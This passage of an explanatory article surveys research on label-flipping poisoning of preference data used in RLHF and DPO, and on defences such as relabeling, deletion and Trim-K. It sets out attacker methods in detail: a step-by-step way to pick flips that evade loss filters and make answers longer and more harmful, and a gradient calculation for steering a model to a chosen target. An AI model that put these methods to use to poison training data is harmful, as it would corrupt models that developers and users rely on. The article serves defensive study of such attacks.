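Re-annotation avoids the choice between losing hard examples and keeping flips, but it can be slow. In the test with rare classes, the filter flagged the half of the images with the highest loss, about 15,500, and only 27% of those were mislabeled. At ten seconds an image, one person would need 43 hours to review them all and correct about 4,200 labels.

The new annotators can also be wrong, especially about hard examples. If three independent annotators are each right 80% of the time about a two-class question, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. For a type of example whose original labels were all correct, relabeling by majority vote would therefore replace about one correct label in ten with a wrong one. A defender could reduce this risk by changing a label only when all three annotators reject it, which would happen to 0.8% of the correct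 labels. But this rule would correct only about half of the flipped labels, so a specialist would need to review the examples on which the annotators disagree.

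## Cleaning flipped preference labels for language models

Developers also train language models on labels that compare two answers instead of naming a class. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores answers, and then tunes the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and tunes the language model directly on the comparisons.

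A preference flip swaps the better answer and the worse one, so relabeling means swapping them back. The defender only has to decide which pairs to swap, not choose among several classes for each one.

### Why disagreement is weak evidence

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* that preferences have no correct answer to check against, so even a person who reads every pair cannot reliably pick out the flips. A photograph of a truck labeled "frog" is mislabeled, but an annotator who prefers the shorter of two recipes may just like short recipes.

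The standard model of preferences, called Bradley–Terry, allows for honest disagreement:

> P(an annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If response A's reward score is one point higher than response B's, an honest annotator still prefers B 27% of the time. If an attacker flips the labels on a random 3% of such pairs, about 28% of the labels then favor B, and fewer than one in twelve of those were flipped.

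Real reward models disagree with people at least as often. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) trained two small reward models on 6,192 unaltered pairs, and each agreed with about 66% of the human labels in a test set. In their attack, the software that trains the reward model secretly flips the labels on pairs that contain hate speech, about a quarter of the data. Flipping all of these lowered agreement only to 59% for one model and 63% for the other.

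An attacker can also pick pairs on which honest annotators would often disagree. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, did this to make a language model write longer answers, which cost more to produce:

1. Find the pairs in which the annotator preferred the shorter answer.
2. Keep those whose two answers get similar scores from a reward model trained on clean data.
3. Of these, flip the pairs with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the training set.

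Under the clean reward model, a flip raises a pair's loss by exactly the gap between the two scores, so a loss filter has difficulty distinguishing flips with a small gap from ordinary pairs. After this attack, the model gave a longer answer than the clean model to 73% of prompts, compared with 57% when the attacker chose at random from the pairs in step 1. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%, compared with 13.7% under random choice.

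### Flips that add up to a target

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) shows how an attacker can calculate which flips will produce a chosen model. The paper studies DPO for log-linear models, which give each answer a probability proportional to exp(θᵀψ). ψ is a fixed list of features of the prompt and answer, and training changes only the weights θ.

Let v be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one, and let p be the probability that the model currently assigns to the given preference. With β a fixed setting of DPO, the gradients for one pair are

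> with the original label: −β(1 − p)v
>
> after a flip: βpv
>
> difference: βv

The current model affects both gradients through p, but p cancels in the difference. At p = 0.9, the gradient changes from −0.1βv to 0.9βv. At p = 0.5, it changes from −0.5βv to 0.5βv. Each flip therefore shifts the gradient by the same vector throughout training. (The same cancellation occurs in ordinary logistic regression, so it is not special to preferences.)

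The attacker picks target parameters θ† and computes g†, the gradient of the clean loss at that point. This gradient is not zero, because the clean loss has its minimum elsewhere. The attacker then looks for label flips that change the gradient by a total of −g†, which makes it zero at θ†. Since the regularized loss has a single minimum, training ends at the target.

Suppose there are two features and g† is (1.0, −0.5). Flipping one pair shifts the gradient by (−0.6, 0.1), and flipping another shifts it by (−0.4, 0.4). Together they shift it by (−1.0, 0.5), which cancels g†, so two flips are enough. Koh and colleagues' KKT attack relies on the same condition, but an attacker who can only flip labels is limited to the vectors already in the dataset and so cannot reach some targets.

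Finding the smallest set of flips is NP-hard. Yang and colleagues offer a slow lattice-based method and a fast greedy one that repeatedly picks the flip best aligned with what remains of the target vector. The published greedy rule ignores the sign of the alignment, so it can pick a flip that pushes in the opposite direction. An attacker could easily fix this flaw.

They also prove limits on the attacker. No feature vector is longer than 1, so each shift has a length of at most 2β, and the attack needs at least ‖g†‖/(2β) flips. With β = 0.1 and a gradient of length 3, that is 15 flips. 100 flips can move the gradient 100 times as far as one flip if the shifts all point the same way, but only ten times as far if they point in unrelated directions. An attack therefore needs fewer flips when many pairs differ in the same way, such as a polite answer against a rude one.

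The experiments used Stanford Human Preferences, a public set of comparisons. Both methods found a set of seven flips among 50 pairs, and the greedy method was also tested with ten flips among 401. In the smaller test, the trained model's answer probabilities differed from the clean model's by a total of 0.224. Its distance from the target was about 0.012.

These tests confirm the calculation but provide little evidence about harm. Yang and colleagues first chose the flips at random and defined the target as the model those flips produce, so a solution always existed and the target was not a harmful behavior. Real language models are also not log-linear. Their features change during training, which changes the effect of a flip. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) analyzes the related problem of steering a reward model to a target with as few flips as possible.

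### Swapping the labels a model disagrees with

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, trained a reward model on all the human labels in two public datasets, then swapped every pair in which the rejected answer got the higher score. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a set of conversations judged for helpfulness and harmlessness, and 20% in TL;DR, a set of summaries. They then ran DPO on the original and relabeled versions of each dataset. The table shows how often another language model, acting as judge, preferred each resulting model to the model before DPO.

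| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Swapped where the reward model disagreed | 55.7% | 60.2% |

With about 4,000 test prompts, the gain on HH-RLHF is too large to be sampling error, but the gain on TL;DR could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that swapping corrected more labels than it spoiled. Swapping may also have helped by making the labels more consistent, even where the original labels reflected an honest minority view.

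In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets, again without an attacker, and found that swapping usually did worse than deletion. They tested five ways of finding suspect pairs with both deletion and swapping, and deletion gave the higher average reward in 16 of the 20 comparisons. The table shows two of the five. One uses reward models trained on the suspect dataset, and the other takes a majority vote of six public reward models. Higher scores are better.

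| Dataset | No cleaning | Own models, delete | Own models, swap | Public models, delete | Public models, swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 6.33 | 5.25 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.89 | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.48 | 6.13 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.53 | 5.21 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

On HH-RLHF, swapping with the dataset's own reward models lowered the score, although a similar procedure had helped Xu and colleagues. One difference is that Yeh and Li's version swaps a fixed share of the pairs, at least 10%, whether or not the reward models score the rejected answer higher. The two studies also tuned different language models and evaluated them differently. Deleting pairs after a vote of public models had the highest average reward on every dataset, perhaps partly because the reward model used for scoring rates answers much as the voting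 models do.

Neither study shows that swapping would undo deliberate flips. If an attacker flips most of the pairs on one topic, the reward model will probably learn the false preference, and the defender will then swap the remaining honest labels. The same thing happens with nearest-neighbor relabeling, and influence scores miss coordinated flips for much the same reason.

Another result from *RLTHF* shows that a model can correct little without outside information. Xu and colleagues started with GPT-4o mini's labels for part of HH-RLHF and cleaned them over five rounds. Without new human labels, the reward model's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 75.7%. With human labels for another 4% of those pairs in each round, it reached 87.7%. They measured accuracy against the swapped labels, so the 87.7% is probably higher than the model's agreement with real people would be.

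### Tests against chosen flips

A few studies have tested filtering against flips that an attacker chose. Wang and colleagues flipped labels to make a model's answers longer, then deleted the 5% of pairs with the highest training loss. This removed about two-fifths of the extra length, but the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%. The filter probably deleted many honest labels, since the attacker had chosen flips that would have a low loss.

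Wu and colleagues had even less success with existing defenses. Their attacker tries to promote or demote particular outcomes, in some versions by flipping the comparisons most similar to those outcomes. In a test on safety training for a language model, flipping 0.3% of the comparisons succeeded nearly 100% of the time, and still did after they applied several defenses designed for other kinds of poisoning. *Best-of-Venom* (2024), which studies an attack that adds new pairs instead of flipping existing ones, also reports that detection was ineffective. Training the reward model and the language model on separate data reduced that attack's effect.

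Flipping a label shifts the gradient by βv, whose length is the same whichever answer the label favors, so a defender can compute how much damage each flip could do without knowing which labels are false. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) propose Trim-K, a filter that deletes the K pairs with the longest vectors, whether or not their labels were flipped. K is the maximum number of flips the defender expects. They prove a limit on how far any K flips can shift the gradient after this filtering, so the guarantee also covers an attacker who knows the rule.

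They tested Trim-K on 160,000 pairs with 30% of the labels flipped, and measured how far the trained model was from one trained on clean labels. When the attacker flipped high-impact pairs, Trim-K reduced this distance from 0.155 to 0.018. Trim-K deletes high-impact pairs, so it is well suited to this attack. When the greedy method chose the flips to reach a target, the distance fell only from 0.130 to 0.118, with the same regularization in both cases.

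Trim-K also discards a lot of data, because a defender who expects 48,000 flips deletes 48,000 pairs. The deleted pairs are those whose answers differ most in their features, so they may be among the most informative. In tests on three datasets, the regularized version helped when the attacker flipped 20% to 30% of the labels, but when fewer were flipped, the defense could do more harm than the attack. It therefore gives little protection against an attack like Wu and colleagues', which needed to flip only 0.3%.

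As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of swapping labels back when an attacker chose which ones to flip. Having public reward models vote on which labels to swap seems the most promising method, because those models were not trained on the attacker's labels. But the attacker can use public models too. When Wang and colleagues replaced the clean reward model in their attack with a public model that rates harmfulness, the attack worked just as well, with 76% of answers longer and 8.3% harmful.

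Many researchers change the training loss instead of the labels. Two early variants of DPO, cDPO and rDPO, assume that every label has the same chance of being flipped. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates a separate chance for each pair from the answers' lengths and the model's probabilities, and in effect swaps the label if that chance exceeds one half. A softer version of Trim-K from 2026 gives high-impact pairs less weight instead of deleting them, but against the greedy attack it reduced the distance from the clean model by only 5%, compared with 9% for deletion.
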